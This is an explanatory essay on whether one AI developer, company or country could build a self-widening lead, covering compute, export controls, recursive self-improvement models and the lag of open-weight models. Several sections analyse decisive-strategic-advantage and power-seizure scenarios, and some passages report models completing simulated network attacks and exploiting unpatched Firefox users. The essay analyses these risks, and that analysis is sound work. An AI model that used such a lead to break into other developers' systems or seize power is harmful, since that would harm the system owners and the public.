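A company that has its chips still needs a building with enough power to run them. Phillips-Robins and colleagues built a financial model of a 100-megawatt data centre and found that opening a year late would cost about $550 million, or 5.5 percent of the centre's lifetime value, while doubling the price of electricity would cost $441 million. The comparison explains why companies care so much about how soon they can get power. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue for faster building in democracies, and they acknowledge that many of the model's assumptions are open to dispute.

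Once a site has been chosen and planned, building typically takes from 22 months in the United Arab Emirates and 24 in the United States to 34 in Britain and 42 in Germany. Chips usually arrive at the end of construction, so the owner of a site that opens 18 months later loses that much computing time but can buy newer chips. At the recent growth rate of 49 percent a year, those chips would deliver about 1.8 times as much performance per dollar.

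When nobody can get more electricity, extra money no longer buys much extra compute. Owners then add compute mainly by replacing old chips with more efficient ones, and performance per watt in the leading supercomputers has grown by a factor of about 1.34 a year. If two companies at the limits of their power supply bought the same chips, their compute would grow at that rate and the ratio between them would stay the same.

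### Chips that a company designs for itself

Google's own chips, called TPUs, account for almost 4 million of its roughly 5 million H100 equivalents, counting chips not yet running. This gives it a supply that doesn't depend on Nvidia's prices or choice of customers, although Google still has to compete for memory and factory capacity.

One commentator, Vladimir Nesov, argues in a series of online comments (*Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*) that the newest TPUs let Google and Anthropic offer larger models to all their users in 2026 and 2027 than OpenAI could offer without them. He adds that OpenAI could catch up sooner if Google supplied it with the chips too. This is a real possibility, since Google already supplies them to Anthropic, one of Google's main competitors.

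### Export controls

Governments can stop a buyer from getting the best chips, however much the buyer would pay. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. But until recently a Chinese company could rent those chips in Malaysia, as Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech* explains.

A November 2026 rule aims to close that route. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), exporters now need a licence to send chips to any data centre that will give companies from China and certain other countries more than the computing power of about 750 H100s. Chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil also need a licence, with an exception for American companies that meet reporting requirements. At 40 percent of peak speed, 750 H100s would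 take more than ten years to do a training run of 10²⁶ operations, so the threshold allows ordinary business use but is too low for training a frontier model.

The rule could matter a lot to Chinese developers. Singh, in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third a year later. If Chinese companies own 5 percent of the world's compute and rent a quarter of what they use, their total share is just under 7 percent. How much of this remote access the rule will remove depends on enforcement. A former OpenAI researcher claims that several Chinese developers trained their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States bans from export to China.

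The controls also push Chinese companies towards domestic suppliers. Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the largest source of AI computing power in China, at least by the speeds in its specifications. A Chinese developer now benefits from progress in the world's best chips only as far as Huawei keeps up or foreign chips get through the controls.

### What six months' priority is worth

Some buyers get new chips before others. Suppose chip performance doubles every year and one system receives every improvement six months before its rivals. Its chips are then always 2^½, or 1.41, times as fast as theirs. If it would otherwise have 10 percent of the world's compute, its share becomes:

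(10 × 1.41) / (10 × 1.41 + 90) = 13.6 percent

The next table gives the result for other lengths of priority, and for the slower pace at which price-performance has recently improved.

| Priority over rivals | Share if chips double every year | Share if they double every 1.7 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 percent | 10 percent |
| 3 months | 11.7 percent | 11.0 percent |
| 6 months | 13.6 percent | 12.0 percent |
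| 12 months | 18.2 percent | 14.3 percent |
| 24 months | 30.8 percent | 20.1 percent |

These figures are generous because they assume the system replaces all its hardware whenever better chips appear. If only half its compute came from the new chips, six months' priority at yearly doubling would give it 11.8 percent.

Chips also tend to improve in jumps, as they did when buyers moved to Blackwell. If chip speed doubled once a year, all at once, the favoured system would have chips twice as fast as everyone else's for six months and the same chips as everyone else for the next six. Its share would rise from 10 percent to 18.2 percent, then fall back to 10 percent.

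If the supplier stops favouring the system, its advantage disappears when the rivals receive the chips. If the supplier favours it with every generation, the advantage stays at a factor of 1.41. Priority could widen the hardware gap only if the rivals had to wait longer for each new generation, or if the system used its extra compute to gain some other advantage.

### Renting, reselling and other suppliers

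Renting makes access to hardware much more equal. It has allowed two companies that own almost no chips to compete with the world's largest owners, and Pilz and colleagues point out that governments and universities can rent companies' systems too. Owners often rent to direct competitors. Anthropic's largest commitments are with Google, SpaceX and Amazon, all of which also develop AI.

In 2026 SpaceX's AI division agreed to rent Anthropic all of the Colossus 1 data centre, with about 300,000 H100 equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 alone equalled about half the compute the division was using at the end of 2025. The deal gave Anthropic hardware it hadn't built, but it also moved compute from the smallest of the five developers to a larger one. In a rental market, chips go to whoever will pay the most, which may be the leading developer.

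Companies that rent computing hardware also depend on a few cloud providers. Amazon, Microsoft and Google received 67 percent of companies' spending on cloud infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, according to CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* (2026), though this covers all cloud computing rather than AI alone. A provider that expected its own AI to beat all its competitors would have little commercial reason to keep renting chips to them, and only contracts or the law might stop it from cutting them off.

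Small customers have paid more than large ones to rent the same chips. CafeF's *Cơn khát GPU AI có dấu hiệu hạ nhiệt* (2026) reports that in late 2026 SpaceX cut its price for short rentals of small Blackwell clusters from $15–15.50 per chip per hour to $10–12. According to New Street Research, this brought small customers close to what large ones such as Anthropic and Google already paid. If so, small customers had been paying roughly 40 percent more, about the same disadvantage as waiting six months for chips when performance per dollar doubles every year.

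Resale also makes hardware available to others. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* cites brokers who believe some AI start-ups reserved more servers than they needed. Export controls can also free up hardware outside the countries they target. CafeF reports that the new American rule has contributed to spare capacity in some Asian markets, which puts downward pressure on rents.

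No single customer controls Nvidia, the main supplier. Its four or five largest customers have together provided about half of its data-centre revenue since 2024, according to company figures reported by Epoch AI. Buyers also have alternatives to Nvidia. AMD supplies Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle, and by the end of 2025 Amazon had provided Anthropic with its own Trainium chips, equivalent to about 500,000 H100s, at a single campus in Indiana.

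### How large a difference in compute matters?

There is no agreement on how much an advantage in compute matters, and most writing on the question is opinion. In the early days of Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project, one online commentator suggested that a threefold advantage doesn't matter, a tenfold one matters as much as technical brilliance, and a hundredfold one is crucial. He gave no data for these thresholds. In Jones's Hex experiments, however, a program with three times its opponent's compute would win about 80 percent of games. But those programs all used the same method, whereas companies differ in their staff, data and techniques, and these differences can easily outweigh a modest difference in hardware.

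Recent experience suggests that a small lead in compute doesn't determine which AI company is ahead. At the end of 2025 Anthropic had about two thirds of OpenAI's compute, yet in the spring of 2026 Second Thoughts considered the race between them too close to call. The essay also judged that Google, Meta and xAI were getting poor results for their money. It was one writer's assessment, based partly on an informal survey of which coding tools people preferred. It also measured each company's results against the chips it owns, and Google's look better when measured against the compute that DeepMind used.

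For countries, having enough compute to bargain with may matter more than the ratio. Europe 2031 argues that foreign governments and companies would hesitate to cut off a continent that held a meaningful share of the world's compute, and its optimistic scenario has Europe aiming for 15 percent. The argument is also an untested opinion.

On the commentator's scale, none of the five American developers has an important advantage over another, since OpenAI had only 2.8 times as much compute as SpaceXAI. The five largest American owners together have about fourteen times as much compute as all Chinese companies, and that advantage would count as important. But those owners compete with one another and rent much of their hardware to customers around the world, so no single AI has close to a fourteenfold advantage.

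## Can a lead in AI development widen by itself?

A lead widens by itself only if being ahead makes the leader grow faster. Chips that everyone can buy leave the ratio between two developers' computing power unchanged. Money, contracts and export rules can change that ratio, but only while one developer keeps benefiting more from them than the other.

### Growth that depends on one's own size

If two economies both grow 10 percent a year, the ratio between them stays the same. This is exponential growth, where the growth rate doesn't depend on size.

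In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), a speculative post from a research organisation, Tom Davidson asks what happens if a larger economy also grows at a higher percentage rate. He uses this equation:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is the starting size, k is a constant and t is the number of years. The growth rate is k times the current size, so an economy that is twice as large grows twice as fast in percentage terms. This is hyperbolic growth, a form of superexponential growth, in which the growth rate rises over time.

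Suppose A starts at 1.0 and B at 0.8, with k = 0.1.

| Year | A | B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 1.33 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 5.0 | 2.22 | 2.25 |
| 9.5 | 20 | 3.33 | 6 |

In the equation, A's size becomes infinite in year 10, so the equation must stop being valid before then. Until that point, B stays exactly two and a half years behind. It reaches A's starting size after two and a half years, and A's year 9.5 size in year 12. A's lead in time never grows, but the difference in size between A and B becomes far larger.

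The result depends on each party's growth rate being set by its own size. If their combined size set the rate for both, the ratio would stay at 1.25, and both would reach infinity sooner, after about five and a half years.

### Could one country outgrow the others?

Davidson applies the equation to countries after artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, by which he means AI and robots that can do both mental and physical work. A country could then turn output into more labour, which would produce more output. He notes that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much. If it did, one country might gain a decisive strategic advantage without attacking anyone.

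His first difficulty is that trading partners share the inputs to growth, so the equation should apply to the trading bloc rather than to each country. The United States produces about 25 percent of world output. If the rest of the world formed a bloc with the other 75 percent, under the equation that bloc's output would become infinite by the time American output had grown by half.

A country therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow everyone else. Davidson thinks AI could push the United States past that point. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he says a similar rise would take the American share to about 70 percent. He must mean an eightfold rise in the ratio of American output to the rest of the world's, since eight times a 25 percent share is 200 percent. That ratio would go from 1 to 3 to 8 to 3, which is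 a 73 percent share. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

A bloc with a majority still needs to grow a great deal to become dominant. If one bloc starts with 60 percent of their combined output and the other with 40, then under the equation the larger bloc reaches 99 percent only after its economy has grown almost 200-fold, while the smaller one has tripled. If growth hits a physical limit earlier, the smaller bloc can catch up.

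No country can make everything it needs, so one that suddenly stopped trading would have to rebuild whole industries, such as the production of chip-making machines. Davidson imagines a break that cuts output everywhere to a third. Each country's share of world output would stay the same, so a country with more than half would still be on course to outgrow the others. It could also separate gradually, or use the threat of a break to negotiate favourable terms. He argues that a few weeks of slower growth would matter little if output were doubling within weeks, but this assumes the rapid growth that is in question.

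### How much of the leader's progress reaches its rivals?

Davidson finds the spread of technology the most convincing objection. The leader has to discover new methods, while followers can copy them. China and Japan grew much faster than the United States for part of the twentieth century by adopting technology that already existed.

AI methods spread in many ways. OpenAI's announcement of o1, an early reasoning model, included a graph that showed performance rising with inference compute, and Davidson thinks the graph alone made it much easier to build similar systems. Competitors can train their own models on the outputs of a model that a company sells. Spies and hackers can steal methods, and buyers can take apart chips and robots. According to *Why AI may not foom*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, Robin Hanson notes that methods also spread through conferences and staff who change employers.

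A small change to Davidson's equation shows how much such leaks matter. Suppose a share f of each party's progress also helps its rival, so that A grows at the rate k(A + fB) and B at the rate k(B + fA). The difference between their growth rates is then:

k(1 − f)(A − B)

The next table starts with the same ratio of 1.25 and shows what it becomes once A has grown 20-fold.

| Share of progress that reaches the rival | Ratio of A to B |
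|---|---|
| None | 6 |
| 50 percent | 1.76 |
| 90 percent | 1.30 |
| All | 1.25 |

Leaks of 50 percent remove most of the widening, but the ratio never falls in this sketch, because the follower can't gain more from a discovery than the leader does. If copying is easier than discovering, as Davidson supposes, the follower can grow faster than the leader and close the gap.

Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013) disagree in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* about how much of a leader's progress would leak to its competitors. "Foom" is their word for a sudden explosion in one AI's abilities. Hanson expects progress to come from many small improvements rather than a few deep insights, and expects companies to learn from one another. Yudkowsky expects a self-rewriting AI to keep the benefits of its improvements, since they go straight into its next version.

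*Why AI may not foom* accepts much of Hanson's view but points out two weaknesses. Conferences and job changes spread what people know, but they may not spread what an AI discovers about itself. And if AI depends on getting many details right, as Hanson believes, an improvement to one system may not work in another with a different design, which would weaken his case for sharing.

Competition can widen a lead or narrow it. If there are only two serious developers, the leader has good reason to keep its discoveries secret. When there are several, the others could overtake the leader by sharing their work, so the leader might do better to join them.

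Governments could try to stop technology from spreading, but Davidson thinks this would take a large, coordinated effort. AI companies would want to sell abroad, where most of the world's workers and factories are. For example, an American AI might instruct German workers in a German factory, and the robots they built would be in Germany. He thinks the groups most likely to try to stop the spread are a small group that has seized power or an alliance that wants to outgrow authoritarian countries.

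Members of such an alliance might also fear the precedent. If 51 of 100 equal partners can leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson replies that a shared ideology or binding commitments could hold the alliance together, and that a single country's government could prevent a split.

He tentatively concludes that the leading AI country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it worked hard to keep its technology from spreading. He doesn't know whether it would. A country that got far enough ahead might make its lead permanent by claiming resources in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth.

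### Could one company do it?

In an appendix, Davidson considers a single AI company. It would first need a monopoly on the best AI, perhaps by automating its research before anyone else and then buying most of the world's AI chips. It would also need more physical capital (factories, machines and buildings) than everyone else combined before another company caught up in AI.

He puts the world's productive capital at about $400 trillion. If the company acquired $1 trillion and had nine months left, its capital would have to double about every month to pass that total, and nine doublings would bring it to $512 trillion. He estimates that capital would double in about one year just after AGI. At that pace the company would have $1.7 trillion after nine months and would need almost nine years to reach $400 trillion, even if nobody else built anything.

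Davidson originally judged this plausible but unlikely. He later added that it was more plausible than he had thought, because he should have started the calculation after a burst of AI-driven software progress, when machines might build other machines much faster. A company can keep secrets more easily than a country, but its government would have strong reasons to stop it from gaining that much industrial power.

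### When AI improves AI

The appendix relies on a feedback loop in software, in which a better AI finds better methods, which produce an even better AI. Unlike the chip-design loop, this loop is not delayed by the need to build new factories.

Better AI does not guarantee faster progress, because researchers usually find the easiest improvements first. The pace depends on how quickly the remaining improvements get harder, as in Bostrom's formula. According to *Why AI may not foom*, progress accelerates only if each doubling of software quality takes less than twice as much work as the one before.

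Yudkowsky compares the loop to a nuclear chain reaction, in which each splitting atom causes k further splits on average. At k = 0.9994 the reaction dies out, while at k = 1.0006 it grows without limit, so a tiny change in k makes an enormous difference. But k doesn't determine how long each round takes. *Why AI may not foom* points out that the two-minute doubling time of Enrico Fermi's first reactor can't be used to predict how fast AI would improve. If each round of AI improvement took six months, k = 1.0006 would mean a doubling time of nearly 600 years.

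He also argues that evolution met no visible obstacle on the way from chimpanzees to humans, whose brains are only about three times larger than expected for a primate of their size. According to the essay, however, evolution could change many things at once, such as the number of neurons and the energy available to them, while an AI confined to its existing hardware could change only its software.

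A more exact version of the condition comes from Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They call growth a self-sustaining acceleration if it speeds up even when the number of researchers and the amount of compute stay fixed. For AI software, this happens if:

return to research × effect of capability on research × effect of better algorithms on capability > 1

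The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency (how little compute a given capability takes) divided by the growth rate of research effort. The team estimates that both have tripled each year, so the return is 1. At that return, keeping progress at the same pace requires doubling research effort each time efficiency doubles.

They measure capability on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, where a doubling of efficiency raises the score by about 4.5 points. For the AI alone to double research effort over those 4.5 points, each point must raise research effort by about 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research 15 percent more productive.

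They estimate the actual figure at 9 percent, based on Anthropic engineers' reports that Claude made them four times as productive and on the 16-point gap between Opus 4.8 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet of February 2025. At that rate, doubling efficiency adds about 48 percent to research effort, less than the 100 percent needed.

The same condition determines whether a software lead widens. Suppose two developers have equal staff and compute and keep all their discoveries secret. Above the threshold, the leader's software improves at a faster rate than the follower's, so the ratio between them rises. Below it, the ratio falls, because the leader's better AI doesn't make up for the greater difficulty of its next discovery. On this estimate, a lead in AI software would currently shrink by itself.

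Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year once all stages of training are counted. If research effort still triples each year, keeping pace through a doubling of efficiency takes only 39 percent more effort. The AI supplies 48 percent, so the condition would already hold. However, they consider the fourfold gain very likely an overestimate, partly because staff labour is only one input to research. A twofold gain would add only about 22 percent per doubling, well below either threshold.

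The effect of AI on research also appears to be rising, so an average over the past year and a half may understate it. By the team's figures, feedback below the threshold still makes long-run progress about 2.3 times as fast as growth in staff and compute alone would. If only one developer had this help, it would pull ahead for as long as that lasted. But Anthropic and OpenAI sell their models, so rivals can use much of the same help.

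### Does the AI need decades to double?

An older estimate in *Why AI may not foom* is far more reassuring. It treats an AI's intelligence as software quality times hardware, u × h, and assumes:

du/dt = r × h × u

Here r stands for how easy further improvements are to find. The essay supposes that AI research began in 2000 and that by 2080 it has produced an AI as capable as all the world's AI researchers together. The AI contains 80 years of research and adds another year's worth each year, a growth rate of 1/80, or 1.25 percent. The essay gives a doubling time of 58 years, but that would need a rate of 1.2 percent. At 1.25 percent, the doubling time is about 55 years.

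The arithmetic error matters much less than the assumption that 80 years of research makes software exactly 80 times as good as one year does. Measured progress has been much faster. Cunningham and colleagues note that the training time needed to match the 2019 model GPT-2 fell 700-fold by 2026. If efficiency triples each year, as in their calculation, an AI that matched the research community would double its efficiency in under eight months. Efficiency isn't the same as intelligence, but that difference is unlikely to explain a factor of nearly 90 between the two doubling times.

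The estimate also holds hardware fixed. If the AI's owner keeps replacing its chips on a constant budget and price-performance doubles every 1.7 years, the essay's equation implies that software quality doubles in under eight years. By then, hardware has improved about 24-fold, so the AI's intelligence has risen almost 50-fold.

This equation also provides an exception to the rule that shared hardware gains leave relative positions unchanged. Suppose A has twice as much hardware as B, so that A's software improves by 2 percent a year and B's by 1 percent. After everyone's hardware doubles, the rates are 4 and 2 percent. A still has twice as much hardware, but its software, which was already improving faster than B's, now pulls ahead twice as fast.

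Commenters on the essay disputed its assumption that doubling the hardware doubles the intelligence. In the worst case for the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, twice the hardware might let a program handle 1,001 cities instead of 1,000. Another objection was that software can approach a limit, since a program that is 25 percent efficient can double its efficiency only twice. Others replied that a human-level AI running 100 times faster, or copied many times, would be dangerous even if it were no cleverer.

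### Could a lack of chips stop the loop?

AI researchers test their ideas by training models, and these experiments already use most of their compute, so automated researchers may have to wait for chips.

How much this matters depends on whether more thinking can replace experiments. Suppose research uses equal parts of labour and experimental compute, and AI multiplies the labour while the compute stays fixed. In the table's middle column, labour can replace compute fairly easily (research output is the square root of their product), while in the last column replacement is hard (output is their harmonic mean).

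| AI multiplies research labour by | Research output if replacement is easy | Research output if replacement is hard |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2× | 1.8× |
| 100 | 10× | 1.98× |
| 1,000 | 32× | 2.00× |

If replacement is hard, even unlimited AI labour only doubles the output. In 2025 Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to find out which case applies by studying how AI companies responded when the relative prices of staff and compute changed. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, describe the results as inconclusive.

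In 2025, Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that new pre-training methods had improved efficiency about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. Better algorithms may therefore be of little use without ever larger training runs. In an extreme version of this idea, capability equals training compute multiplied by either algorithm quality or training compute, whichever is smaller. If both are 10, capability is 100, and raising algorithm quality to 1,000 changes nothing until the developer gets more chips. But researchers may have found methods that suit large runs simply because their compute was growing. With a fixed supply, they might look for methods that don't need larger runs.

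Those who expect the loop to continue point to the size of the possible speed-up. According to *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in 2025 that automating AI research could make software progress three to six times as fast. Software that now doubles in efficiency every six months would then double every one to two months.

Davidson and three other economists added in 2026 that compute need not stay fixed, because the money a better AI earns can buy chips and data. Their model combines these economic loops with the software loop, so growth can accelerate even when neither kind of loop could accelerate it alone. Cunningham and colleagues expect the economic loops to be slower than the software loop, and limits on power, capital or the size of the economy could eventually halt them.

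Neither side has the data to settle the dispute, because AI companies don't publish how they divide their research spending. A small lead in software might grow quickly if thinking can replace experiments. Otherwise, the developer with the most chips for experiments has the advantage, and the rental contracts and supply limits described earlier still hold the leader back.

### What developers report about automated research

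The figures behind these calculations come mostly from the companies that sell the AI. Cunningham and colleagues collect the following:

| Measure | Result | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity gain among technical workers | 1.4 to 2 times | METR, from workers' own estimates |
| Productivity gain among Anthropic staff | about 4 times | Anthropic, from staff's own estimates |
| Lines of code merged per engineer per day, 2024 to mid-2026 | about 8 times as many | Anthropic |
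| How often Claude chose better than people in AI research decisions | 50 percent for 2025 models, 64 percent in April 2026 | Anthropic |
| Share of research compute used to run coding models internally | 100 times as large after six months | OpenAI |

These figures all point upwards, but none measures how much faster research gets done. An engineer can merge eight times as much code without making eight times as many discoveries. OpenAI's figure shows that the company considers its models worth a great deal of compute, but a share that starts tiny can still be small after rising a hundredfold.

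In Anthropic's tests, Claude Mythos Preview beat people who had up to 40 hours to solve well-defined optimisation problems, but models still often fail at complicated debugging. METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic, described earlier, is more relevant to whether a lead can widen by itself.

This unevenness could produce what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. If AI can improve only one of two equally costly parts of training, then by Amdahl's law it can at most halve the total cost before progress stalls. AI might also get much better at tasks whose results a computer can check, including parts of AI development, without improving nearly as much at diplomacy or business. A developer could then have a large and growing lead in AI research but only a modest lead in the abilities needed to prevail over its rivals.

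In a METR forecasting study of August 2025, the median expert gave a 20 percent chance that growth in effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) would triple by 2029. Superforecasters, people with a strong forecasting record, gave 8 percent. These forecasts predate most of the figures in the table.

### A leader and a follower

Tobias Sytsma of RAND, an American research organisation, combines feedback, diffusion and hardware in one model. Sytsma compares two economies rather than two AI systems, and assumes that AI can replace human labour completely. The technology gap x measures how much better the leader's AI is, and the deployment gap z how much more widely its economy uses AI. Both are logarithms, so a gap of zero means equality. Once the leader's initial head start has ended, and as long as hardware is plentiful:

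dx/dt = ax + βz

dz/dt = ρx + dz

(In the second equation, the last term is a constant d times z.) The constant a is negative if the follower copies technology faster than the leader's better AI extends its lead, and positive if the leader's AI wins that race. The constant d is negative because the follower's use of AI tends to catch up. β is how much using AI widely helps to improve it, and ρ how much better AI encourages wider use. The gaps widen by themselves if a + d is positive, or if:

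βρ > a × d

A lead can therefore widen even when each gap would close on its own. In one of Sytsma's examples, a and d are both −0.2, so each gap alone would halve in about three and a half years. But β and ρ are both 0.9, so their product, 0.81, is far larger than the product of a and d, 0.04, and the lead grows even without self-improving AI.

A hardware shortage can change whether the lead widens. For example, if a and d are both −0.15, β is 0.2 and ρ is 0.4, the lead would widen if chips were plentiful, because βρ (0.08) is greater than ad (0.0225). Limited hardware keeps the leader from deploying its AI fast enough, so the gap stays bounded. But if the leader turns its higher income into hardware quickly enough, the shortage hurts the follower more and the gap widens.

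Sytsma simulated 20 years of competition between a leader and a follower thousands of times, with constants drawn at random from wide ranges. The gaps between them closed in only about 20 percent of the runs. The leader's income reached 100 times the follower's in 39 to 62 percent of runs, depending on the length of the head start and the speed of investment. Extending the head start from 3 to 24 months barely changed how often the gaps closed, but made hundredfold income gaps more common.

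The simulations show which assumptions produce a runaway lead, but not how likely those assumptions are, so these percentages are not probabilities for the real world. In 96 percent of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap, a was positive. Sytsma drew its value evenly from between −0.30 and 0.50, which makes it positive in about 62 percent of all runs by assumption. He took the upper limit from Eth and Davidson's work, but had to guess how much of a software speed-up the follower would fail to copy. He also drew β and ρ evenly from between 0 and 1, and acknowledged that no evidence exists for either. With these ranges, about 86 percent of the runs in which a is negative would still meet the condition βρ > a × d if hardware were plentiful.

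The runs are more useful for comparing a follower's options. Sytsma tested a package of measures that slow the leader's research and limit its access to hardware, starting when the leader's income reached five times the follower's. When *a* was negative, a medium-strength package prevented a hundredfold gap in 68 percent of the runs that would otherwise have reached one. When *a* was positive, it did so in only 6 percent, and the strongest package did so in 12 percent.

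## How large is the gap today, and how large a gap would one system need?

Since early 2024 no AI model has stayed ahead for long. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, OpenAI's GPT-4 led for about a year after its release in March 2023. Epoch AI puts the next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, at a little over three months. First place has changed hands 17 times since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

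A model loses first place as soon as one strong rival passes it. Weaker rivals take longer to reach the same level, so the size of the gap depends on which rivals we count.

### How far behind the followers are

Anyone can download and run an *open-weight* model, so the lag between these models and the best models shows how long a capability takes to reach nearly everyone. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which it would have matched the best model of any kind. The average lag was four months.

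This was a lenient test. Epoch AI refitted its index many times to randomly resampled benchmark results, and counted the open-weight model as level if it beat the older leader in at least 5 percent of the refits. Requiring a higher score outright raised the lag to six months. The average difference in score was 8 points, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 7 to 11. Epoch AI also estimates that the frontier has gained about 15 points a year since April 2024. At that rate, 8 points is a little over six months of progress, so the six-month lag fits the scores better.

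Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so this gap overlaps with the one between China and the United States. Epoch AI finds that every frontier model since 2023 has been American and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of 4 to 14. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind.

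In July the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, and some observers thought it had nearly closed the gap. On one widely used ranking it trailed only two American models, both very recent. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* reports that Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute thought it had overturned the usual estimate of a six-to-eight-month lag. But The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that when CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Kimi K3 together, it did much worse than the leading American models on offensive hacking tasks. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them to the public tests. A lag of several months therefore still seems more likely than one of a few weeks.

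AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measures the lag in hacking skills alone. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on 70 short tasks as the best models from four months earlier. On simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a long attack by itself, it matched a leading model from almost seven months earlier. Open-weight models from most of 2025 had lagged by six to ten months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a newer estimate, dated October 2026, of six to seven months for GLM-5.3. The two organisations use different tests, so the newer estimate doesn't show that the gap has widened again.

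Time horizons have recently doubled about every four months, so a model four months ahead can complete tasks about twice as long. The table applies this pace to each lag.

| Gap | Lag | How much longer the leader's tasks are |
|---|---|---|
| Median stay in first place since February 2024 | 7 weeks | 1.3× |
| Open-weight models behind the frontier, early 2026 | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) | 2× (2.8×) |
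| Open-weight models in hacking, AISI | 4–7 months | 2–3.4× |
| Chinese models behind American ones, average since 2023 | 7 months | 3.4× |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI | 8 months | 4× |
| Largest gap between Chinese and American models since 2023 | 14 months | 11× |

The last row is an overestimate if the 14-month gap occurred before progress sped up. The conversion also assumes that followers move along the same curve as the leader, which nobody has checked for most kinds of work.

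### What the measurements miss

Outsiders can compare only the models they can test, and Epoch AI points out that leading companies don't always release their most capable ones, for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. Suppose a company uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, and a rival releases an equally capable model four months later. The measured lag is four months, but the company's true lead is seven months if the rival released its model as soon as it was built. If the rival also used its model internally for three months first, the true lead is four months.

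Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic at first offered only to selected partners, had a short lead over one rival and a much longer one over others. AISI tests models on a simulated company network with about 20 machines. A full attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all the steps, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had also done so by May. GLM-5.2, released in June, stalled at around step 11. The network has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so completing the attack is only weak evidence that a model could break into a well-defended network.

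During such a lead, the developer decides who gets to use the new capability. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that partners used Mythos Preview to find and fix software bugs before its public release. AISI describes the lag of open-weight models as time for defenders to prepare. A leader with hostile aims could instead use those months to break into systems, perhaps including those of other AI developers, before their owners repaired them. How much it gained would depend on how quickly the owners noticed.

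A lead in hacking ability doesn't make the leader safe from followers, who can do a lot of damage with models that are months behind. Epoch AI researchers reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could be used to find, from published Firefox fixes, ways to attack users who hadn't yet received them. This worked for six releases, at about $1,000 each.

### The 10,000-fold estimate

All these leads are tiny compared with what the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thought a small group would need. In a guest text for *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), a post in an online reading group on Bostrom's book, he estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become something like 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. He thought such a jump was conceivable but unlikely.

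Christiano argued from how technologies normally spread. A small group does research more slowly than everyone else combined unless its methods are good enough to make up for its size. It usually earns most by selling or leasing its inventions, which spreads the technology. Countries at war keep more of their technology to themselves, but he expected them to form coalitions and share it until only a handful of factions remained. Anyone who expects AI to give one group a decisive strategic advantage therefore has to explain why AI is different.

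He did not show how he arrived at 10,000, but the figure can be checked roughly. A billion dollars multiplied by 10,000 is $10 trillion, an eighth of the roughly $80 trillion the world produced in 2014. Christiano acknowledged in the comments that this would be only a modest fraction of world output. He added that a 1,000-fold gain would leave the team smaller than the world's militaries, which then spent about $1.8 trillion a year.

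The commenter diegocaleiro objected that a group doesn't need to outproduce the world. It might need to control only a small, well-chosen part, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere. It could also steal wealth faster than the rest of the world created it. He later suggested mixing methods, as the Italian mafia has done by running legal businesses, controlling part of the police and destroying cooperation among the rest.

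Christiano replied that theft works only for a group that is better at it than everyone else. War also takes large investments in people and equipment, and he thought AI looked better suited to production. A company that came to dominate the economy would be much more likely to have governments seize its assets than to get away with robbing the world. But he accepted a version of the objection. If one resource, such as the capacity to do AI research, suddenly became far more valuable, a company with 0.01 percent of the world's resources might then hold 90 percent. That could give it a decisive strategic advantage, but only if the change was abrupt and unexpected, which he thought fairly unlikely.

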